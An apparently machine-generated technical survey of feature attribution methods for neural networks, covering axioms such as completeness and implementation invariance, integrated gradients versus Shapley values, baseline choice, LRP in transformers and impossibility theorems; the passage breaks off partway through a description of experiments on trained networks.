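# Axiomatic Constraints on Feature Attributions: Attribution Priors, Psychological Axioms and Faithful Explanations

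## Feature attributions and the lack of reference explanations

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number representing how much that feature contributed to the output. A feature attribution is a saliency map when it is drawn as a picture in which the important pixels are bright, or as text with the important words highlighted.

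People want feature attributions for practical reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician checking whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the cause of a wrong prediction. It also cites American credit law, which requires lenders to state the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant.

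In all these cases the attributions need to be correct. Researchers can check a neural network classifier's predictions against labels, but they have no reference attributions to check its explanations against. Many therefore start from properties that a good explanation should have, for instance that the contributions add up to the output. They use these properties to choose a method, shape an explanation or train a model.

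### A linear model

Suppose a lender computes

$$\text{score} = 4 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{missed payments},$$

with income in thousands of dollars a month. An applicant who earns 6 and has missed one payment scores 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. Income contributed +3 and the missed payment −2, and few people would quarrel with that. Each contribution is weight times input, and practitioners regularly look at these products when they debug a linear model, according to Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The answer is safe because each feature acts alone: clearing the missed payment adds 2 points for a rich applicant and a poor one alike.

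Even this example depends on a choice of comparison. The two contributions explain why the applicant scores 5 rather than 4, the score of somebody with no income and no missed payments. If we instead compare the applicant with a typical one, who earns 5 and, like the applicant, has missed one payment, income contributes only +0.5 and missed payments contribute nothing. The input used for comparison, which represents the absence of information, is called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues include it in their definition of an attribution.

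A second problem, which is easier to overlook, is that attributions describe the model rather than the process that generated the data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, consider two measurements, one of signal plus noise and one of the noise alone. A model that subtracts the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 5 and the noise 2, the measurements are 7 and 2, and their contributions are +7 and −2. The noise measurement gets a sizeable contribution although it carries no information about the signal. This is correct as an account of the model, which does use that measurement, but would mislead as an account of the world. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also distinguishes the features responsible for the label in the data-generating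 process from those that influence the model's prediction.

### Features that interact

The trouble with networks begins when the effect of one feature depends on another. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use a toy scene classifier whose score for "study room" is

$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}},$$

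where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it is not. With all three objects present the score is 5. The book earns 3 of that by itself, but the other 2 points appear only when all three objects are there, and the formula does not settle how to divide them.

One method removes each object in turn and records how much the score drops. Removing the book takes the score from 5 to 0, so the book gets 5. The desk and the lamp get 2 each. These numbers add up to 9, although the score is only 5, because the 2 points that depend on all three objects are counted three times. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, splits those 2 points equally among the three objects, so the book gets 3⅔ and the other two get ⅔ each. Deng and colleagues show that fourteen well-known methods differ mainly in how they divide such shared effects. They argue that a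 faithful method must divide each shared effect completely, and only among the features that produce it.

The conditions of Deng and colleagues rule out some methods without settling on one. For example, suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is zero for both features, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, moves both features from the baseline to the input in a straight line. x₁ is the smaller of the two along that line, so it gets the whole credit of 1. The Shapley approach switches the features on one at a time. Whichever comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature ½. Both methods meet the conditions, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

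Attribution methods also disagree beyond toy functions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods rank the features identically.) Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. But an attribution that credits a feature the model ignores is wrong, and stated properties are useful because they can rule out such errors.

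Gradient attribution is the most direct way to extend the linear answer to a network. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start from a linear score, where the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. They then approximate the network near a given image by a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. To draw the saliency map, they take the absolute values of these derivatives and, for a colour image, keep the largest across the colour channels at each pixel. The method is quick because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel. A large value at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Unlike in a linear model, where the slope is the same everywhere, this holds only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image.

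With language models, researchers must also choose which output to explain, such as the next word or the whole reply. A chatbot's earlier words become inputs to its next word, so an attribution for that word may correctly give them most of the credit without showing how the user's prompt shaped the reply. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls it a fallacy to treat such an attribution as an explanation of the prompt's effect on the reply.

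### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate the two, which they consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to distrust it.

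An explanation can help people without being faithful, so its usefulness is not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

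### Why reference explanations are missing

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers cannot collect faithful explanations to train or score against, as they do with correct labels. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anybody who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot supply faithful explanations as training data.

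People can supply their own view of which features matter, but collecting it is expensive. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) puts the price of labelling an image at 1.2 cents and of marking its important region at 3.6 cents. It still recommends buying both, because models trained with the marked regions needed at most a third as many images, and sometimes a tenth. At those prices, an image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label, so marking regions saves money only when it reduces the number of images needed by more than a factor of four.

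Results from a much larger medical data set are less encouraging. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) had 99,125 passages that specialists had highlighted in cancer pathology reports as evidence for where the cancer began. Adding about 97,000 of these passages to the training data raised a standard model's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports raised it to 90.3%.

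Faithfulness is a more serious problem than cost. The specialists in that study highlighted a passage when they disagreed with the diagnosis an automatic system had ranked first. Their highlights are evidence for the right diagnosis, so they can hardly explain why the system preferred another one. Metzner and colleagues assume that the highlights are plausible but warn that they may not be faithful.

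The gap between the features people use and those models use also seems to be growing, at least in vision. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) collected human importance maps through an online game in which players highlight the parts of a picture that identify the object. They compared these with gradient maps from hundreds of image classifiers. The maps from the classifier that agreed best with people explained about half of the variation in the human maps, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate classifiers. Some relied on backgrounds and even watermarks. The comparison assumes that gradient maps show what a classifier uses, which is partly what is in dispute. But if it is roughly right, training explanations to match human maps would hide a classifier's reliance on watermarks from the people who most need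 to know about it.

Language models that explain themselves in words run into the same difficulty. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, wanted examples of models correctly naming the word behind their own classification, and they state that fully faithful explanations "are unavailable". They made substitutes. For a text $x$ to which the model gives the label $\hat{y}$, they blank out each word $w$ in turn and compute

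$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w}),$$

the fall in the probability of the model's own answer. The word with the largest fall becomes the "pseudo-faithful" explanation. An explanation passes their check if blanking out the named word changes the model's answer. On a sentiment task with a 7-billion-parameter model the substitutes passed 34% of the time, against 12% for the words that the model had named unprompted by any such training. That is a clear improvement, but about two substitutes in three still failed. Either the procedure picked the wrong word or no single word decided the answer, and the check cannot tell these apart.

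Other tests that need no reference explanation have a similar weakness. Two common tests are sufficiency, which checks whether the named words alone preserve the model's confidence, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether deleting them reduces it. For example, a classifier's confidence that a film review is positive might be 0.6 if the review contains "superb" or "delightful" or both, plus 0.4 if it contains "recommend". In a review with all three words, "superb" alone preserves 0.6 and "recommend" alone preserves 0.4, so sufficiency ranks "superb" higher. But deleting "superb" changes nothing, because "delightful" remains, while deleting "recommend" lowers confidence by 0.4, so comprehensiveness ranks "recommend" higher. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third called infidelity, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

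Researchers know the correct explanations in one setting, artificial data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* uses synthetic inputs from which an experimenter can remove a feature cleanly. Removing a feature from a photograph means replacing it with something else, and the model may react to the replacement. Passing a test on synthetic data is meaningful evidence for a method, but the model and task are far simpler than those people want explained.

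### Three places where a property can act

Axioms can constrain the rule that computes attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues state a set of axioms, discard the methods that violate them, and derive integrated gradients from what is left. This approach does not change the model, and it applies the same rule to every input.

Researchers can also impose properties on an individual explanation. Most methods encourage properties such as smoothness only indirectly, through how they compute attributions. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, instead hold the model fixed and search for the attributions that best satisfy a weighted mixture of faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity. The weights matter because these properties conflict unless the model is linear.

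A model can also be trained to have attributions with the property. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) do this in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* by adding a penalty, called an attribution prior, for attributions that lack it.

Smoothing an attribution map after training and training the model with a smoothness penalty can differ in how faithful the resulting map is to the model. Suppose someone wants neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions, but the model depends on a few scattered pixels. Smoothing the finished map makes it prettier but less accurate, and Erion and colleagues warn that maps smoothed after training may not be faithful to the model. Training with a smoothness penalty can make the model depend on broader regions, in which case the smooth map is accurate, but this isn't guaranteed. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by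 Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to imitate another model's predictions while producing different explanations. Training can evidently change an explanation without changing the model's decisions.

All three approaches are attractive because specifying a property takes about as much work for ten inputs as for ten million. By contrast, marking the important region in each of the 1.2 million training images that Simonyan and colleagues used would cost about $43,000, at 3.6 cents per image. Early versions of training on attributions needed such marks, a yes or no for every feature of every example. The penalties of Erion and colleagues need no target value for any feature; somebody writes the formula once and a computer evaluates it on each example. A formula also still applies when the model changes, whereas a faithful reference explanation, if anyone had one, would describe only one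 model and would no longer apply once developers retrained it. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, also note that researchers can check such formulas by computation before they pay for studies with people.

But a formula may be easy to apply because it places few constraints on the attribution. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) argues that training methods without human annotation can settle on meaningless regions of an image. In the study-room example, an attribution that gave all 5 points to the lamp would add up to the output exactly, but it would be absurd because the lamp without the book scores nothing. A smooth map or a short list of words can be just as wrong and look much better. We should therefore check whether each property makes explanations more faithful or only makes them look good.

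## Integrated gradients: axioms that select a method

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a test of attributions that they trusted. One common test alters the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls, but the score may fall only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box drawn around the object, but a network may reasonably use the surroundings too. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, pixels on a leaf also receive attribution. A bad result can therefore come from the altered images, the network or the attribution method, and these tests cannot show which. Axioms apply to the method alone, so they can at least rule out faults there.

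### The axioms

Let F be the function that a network computes, x the input and x′ the baseline. Six axioms recur in this literature:

- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Dummy: a feature on which F never depends gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
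- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: the attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Completeness matters most when people use the model's score as a number, such as an insurance premium, rather than only to pick the top label. Linearity suits a model that averages several others, because its attributions are then the average of theirs. The case for implementation invariance is that two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd for their explanations to differ.

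### Saturation

Gradients satisfy implementation invariance but break sensitivity. Take the one-feature network

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output has risen from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature that could have raised it. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and x gets no credit.

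Researchers call this flattening "saturation", and it happens in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of an image classifier as an image fades in from the baseline. The score for the correct class climbs early and then barely moves, so the gradient at the full image doesn't reflect most of the rise.

Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, have the same flaw because they pass credit back through a ReLU only if it is switched on at the input. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid this flaw by comparing the input with a baseline and taking one large step over the flat region. But they pass credit back layer by layer, which breaks implementation invariance because the chain rule does not hold for large steps.

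*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) gives a simple example with a recent version of LRP, which splits the credit equally between the two factors at every multiplication. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If it multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, x₃ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the function is the same, but x₁ gets the 12 instead.

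### The method

Integrated gradients keeps the gradient but evaluates it all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope in feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. In the saturated example, the point is 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is ½. The feature travels a distance of 2, so its attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole rise in the output.

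As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope of F in feature i. Integrating this rate over the whole line gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating each feature's term separately gives that feature's attribution, so the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), as completeness requires.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Developers can check the total against completeness and add points if the error is too large.

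The method has also exposed a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the architecture did not fully combine its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not distinguish these atoms. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a convincing picture, because inspecting the architecture confirmed what the attributions suggested.

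### Shapley values and SHAP

The main rival is the Shapley value, which switches the features on one at a time and averages over all orders. For n features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where N is the set of all features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

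Most networks cannot run with features missing, so v(S) needs a definition. One option is to fill the gaps with baseline values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which instead defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley formula with three properties. Local accuracy is a form of completeness, and missingness gives zero attribution to absent features. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution must not fall. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one term per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

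*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) identifies two problems. The first is that the theorem wrongly treats symmetry as redundant. Adding the features in one fixed order, instead of averaging over orders, also satisfies all three properties. For x₁x₂x₃, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, this method attributes the whole output to the last feature added, while Shapley attributes a third to each.

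The second problem is that the axioms apply to v rather than to the model, and people choose v in different ways. Suppose the model is y² and ignores a second feature x. In the data, (x, y) is nearly always (1, 1) or (1, 2) and very rarely (5, 5). For the input (5, 5), learning x reveals y, so learning either feature first raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25. SHAP with these conditional expectations splits the increase of 22.5 equally, so x gets 11.25 although the model doesn't use it. This may fairly describe the information x carries, but as a description of the model it breaks the dummy axiom. Treating the features as independent, an approximation Lundberg and Lee suggest, removes the problem.

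### One function, two answers

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree about smooth functions as well as about min(x₁, x₂). Take f = x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line both features equal α, the slope in x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², and the slope in x₂ is x₁² = α². Integrated gradients therefore gives

$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

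The Shapley value gives each feature ½, as it did for min(x₁, x₂), because the output again rises only once both features are switched on.

Both answers add up to 1, and both methods satisfy linearity and dummy for every function, so these axioms favor neither. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prefer the first answer. They show that, for a product of powers with a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, it gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value still gives x₁ half, a split they consider naive.

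Their preference is reasonable but not compelling. If a developer gives the model u = x₁² as a feature instead of x₁, the same calculation becomes ux₂, and integrated gradients gives ½ to each feature. The Shapley value doesn't change, because it depends only on the endpoints. Whether the exponent should count depends on whether x₁ or its square is the natural quantity, which none of the six axioms determines.

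### What the uniqueness proofs establish

Integrated gradients is one of the path methods, which follow a route from the baseline to the input and credit each feature with the change in output caused by that feature's own movement. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates this with F = x₁x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If we draw the route in a unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical, the attribution of x₁ is the area below the route and that of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always add up to 1. The diagonal gives each feature ½, while a route along the bottom and then up the right side gives x₂ all the credit.

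Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims about path methods, both of which needed correction. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, satisfies the same axioms.

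The first claim rests on a theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall, so negative attributions must be allowed, but allowing them also admits routes that double back. For example, suppose the route for x₁x₂ goes once counterclockwise around the square from (0, 0), then along the bottom and up the right side to (1, 1). It gives x₁ an attribution of −1 and x₂ an attribution of +2. The total is correct and the method satisfies linearity and dummy, but x₁'s attribution is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output.

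Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such routes with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. They prove that the only remaining methods are then averages over monotone routes, along which no feature reverses direction. They also found that the mistake undermined a later uniqueness proof for integrated gradients by Sundararajan and Najmi.

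The second claim is false because symmetry restricts the route only when two features start at equal values and end at equal values. Lerma and Lucas construct a counterexample, a route that satisfies the axiom but is straight in those cases and curved in all others. They call it artificial and see no reason to use it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn collect the corrected results and add new ones. The results in the first four rows below hold for networks built from smooth layers and ReLU units, wherever the integrals exist. The result in the last row holds for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near each point.

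| Methods considered | Conditions | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Averages over monotone routes, including integrated gradients and Shapley values |
| Methods that follow a single monotone route | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Integrated gradients |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated gradients |
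| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity | Integrated gradients |
| All methods with a baseline | Credit in proportion to exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation | Integrated gradients |

Affine scale invariance means that changing units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if F is never steeper in one feature than G is in another, the first feature gets no more credit per unit of movement than the second.

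The proofs are sound, but the conditions that single out integrated gradients are much less obvious than dummy or completeness. The second row excludes the Shapley value only because it leaves out methods that average over routes. Proportionality comes from the problem of dividing returns among investors, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks more sensible there than in machine learning. The condition in the last row comes close to assuming the conclusion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best method, and treat the extra axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is suitable. Somebody who rejects those axioms still has good reason to use a method from the first row, but no reason to prefer integrated gradients.

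A further difficulty is that ReLU units can leave integrated gradients undefined. For max(x₁, x₂), the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) runs along the crease, where the function has no partial derivatives. Completeness therefore requires the network to have a gradient at almost every point of the line, a condition that Lerma and Lucas supply. Attributions can also jump near a crease. With min(x₁, x₂) and a zero baseline, all the attribution goes to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and to x₂ at (1.01, 1), although the two inputs are nearly the same.

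### Choosing the baseline

None of these results determines the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image, or zero vectors in place of the words of a text. A low score alone is not enough. An attacker can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the alteration.

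When the baseline is a black image, black pixels never get any credit, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for them. Even if a network recognises a blackbird by its black feathers, integrated gradients will give those feathers no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example, in which a patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be in mortal danger, but with a baseline of 0 this feature gets no credit for the predicted risk.

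Choosing a different monotone route cannot help, because a feature that starts and ends at the same value stays constant along the route and gets zero attribution. Every method in the first row of the table has this limitation, including the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. The limitation is sometimes useful. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant in features such as age, so that all the attribution goes to features the applicant can change.

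For images, people have tried several other baselines, each with its own drawback:

- The valid image farthest from the input has no matching pixels, but it contains a good deal of information about the input.
- A blurred copy looks like missing information to a person, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Random noise will match some pixels by chance, unless one averages over many samples.

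Using real training examples as baselines and averaging the results gives expected gradients, a method used to train models with attribution priors. Completeness then means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baselines.

The choice of baseline makes a large practical difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored attributions for 500 photographs with a test based on inserting and deleting pixels, where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which restores coarse detail before fine detail instead of following a straight line, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345. The near doubling of the integrated gradients score between the black and blurred baselines is hard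 to dismiss, even though such tests are open to the original objection about altered images. *FRInGe* (2026) also warns that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations.

The baseline is probably best seen as part of the question that an attribution answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this as an advantage, since an explicit baseline makes the comparison clear. It adds that the average state of a physical system may never occur, in which case the method relies on the model's behaviour in conditions that were absent from its training data.

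### Inside networks and in transformers

The same integral can assign credit to units inside a network. As the input moves along the straight line, each internal unit's activation changes, and the unit's conductance is the part of the change in output that flows through it. Lundstrom and colleagues extended this to parts of an image. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked the units of one layer by their contribution to the attributions around the right-hand light and switched off the top 1%. The network's confidence rose only from 0.981 to 0.996, but the attributions moved to the left-hand light. Switching units off tests the network directly, so the result supports the ranking more strongly than an attribution map could.

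Researchers also measure attribution between two hidden layers, treating the activations of the earlier layer as the input and one activation of the later layer as the output. Choosing a baseline is harder in this case, because a hidden activation has no obvious equivalent of a black image. The average activation could serve as the baseline, but feeding one layer's average through the network does not generally produce the next layer's average, so attributions for successive layers start from inconsistent baselines. The axioms also fit less well, because an internal unit can rise and fall again while the input moves steadily. Conductance may therefore follow a path that doubles back, which non-decreasing positivity excludes.

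You et al. compared several methods with leave-one-out, which removes inputs one at a time, as in the study-room example. They first built two small image classifiers that computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in different orders. Integrated gradients gave both classifiers the same attributions. AttnLRP, the version of LRP that halves credit at multiplications, gave them different attributions, with a correlation of 0.79.

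They then tested BERT, a transformer language model, on film reviews. A transformer combines information from different words by taking weighted sums, and AttnLRP divides credit between the weights and the things summed. CP-LRP, an older variant, treats the weights as fixed and gives them no credit. The correlations with leave-one-out were:

| Method | Single sentences (SST) | Whole reviews (IMDB) |
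|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The method that satisfies the axioms agreed with leave-one-out no better than chance, and a method that breaks one of them agreed with it more closely. You and colleagues conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient.

Leave-one-out counts shared effects more than once and gives no credit to interchangeable words such as "superb" and "delightful", so low agreement with it does not prove that integrated gradients is unfaithful. But integrated gradients also did badly when You and colleagues removed many words together. On whole reviews, the output stayed higher when they removed the supposedly most important passages first than when they removed the least important first. A faithful method should produce the opposite result. Both LRP variants passed the same test,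 so damage to the text cannot fully explain the failure. One possible cause is the straight-line path, which passes through blends of word vectors that do not correspond to any text the model has processed.

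## Impossibility theorems: what the axioms do not guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to integrated gradients along every path and to Shapley values. The poor results of integrated gradients on film reviews, by contrast, might be peculiar to word vectors or to the straight-line path. The limit concerns what a user can infer from attributions about how a model behaves near the input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help (recourse), and a hospital may want to know whether a network's diagnosis depends on a watermark on the X-ray (a spurious feature).

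People already use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. For moderately rich models, no complete and linear method can guarantee that such an inference beats random guessing.

### An attribution with the wrong sign

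Under completeness, a feature can have a negative attribution even when raising it would raise the output. The one-feature model f(x) = x² − x shows this at the input x = 1, with a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal chance. The model outputs 0 at the input, −0.16 at 0.8 and 1.44 at −0.8, so its average baseline output is 0.64. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11.

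The value −0.64 still correctly measures how the output compares with its average over the baseline, but it doesn't determine the slope.

This function is not a rare exception. Suppose the model is ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. With the same input and baseline, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens in 31% of draws. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for axⁿ − x with any power n of at least 2. If the baseline averages zero and the average of its nth power is between ½ and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of models.

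### The theorem

The main theorem treats the user as running a statistical test. The user picks one feature of one input and considers two ways the model might behave within a distance δ of that input, say "rising" and "falling". Using only the attributions, the user then decides whether to reject "rising".

Specificity is the probability of keeping "rising" when it is true. Sensitivity (in the statistical sense, not the axiom) is the probability of rejecting "rising" when "falling" is true. Both are worst cases over all models that behave in the stated way. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Any test that ignores the model has scores that add up to 1. For example, a coin flip scores ½ on both, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

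The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary in some interval around its present value, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling in that interval but more than δ away. A black image usually meets this condition.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that have either behaviour near the input and continue in straight pieces farther away. ReLU networks of modest size can represent such functions.

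For any complete and linear method, and any test that uses only its attributions, it then follows that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

So no test is guaranteed to do better than guessing. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section. It means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Any method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity in the earlier sense also meets this condition.

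Two simple models, |x − ½| and −|x − ½|, show why the theorem holds. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the first equals ½ at both points and the second equals −½ at both, so completeness gives x an attribution of 0 in each model. Yet at x = 1 the first model is rising and the second is falling. A user who sees only the 0 must reject "rising" with the same probability p in both cases. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, which gives the bound.

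The full proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours. It keeps the chosen behaviour near the input and tilts the function farther away, which changes the average output over the baseline. Under completeness, the attribution depends on that average, so a suitable tilt produces any desired attribution. Functions with the same local behaviour can also have different attributions. For example, x and |x − ½| have the same slope around x = 1, but their attributions are 1 and 0.

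Plain gradients do not have this weakness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always reveals whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the change is. In the saturated network of the previous section, the gradient of 0 at x = 2 did not help explain why the output had risen from 0 to 1, but it correctly showed that a small change to x would leave the output unchanged. Integrated gradients attributed the full rise of 1 to x, but that value does not show that the output is flat around x = 2.

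### Trained networks

A worst case over all possible models might be irrelevant to the models that training produces. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular data sets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone age) and three image data sets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10's small photographs). For each data set, they trained 10 networks to similar accuracy from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples.

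They obtained the correct answers by direct experiment. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example and varied only that feature, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The recourse task was to determine whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, and the test predicted "up" if the attribution exceeded a threshold. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison group, and the test used the absolute value of the attribution. They tried 40 thresholds for each test.

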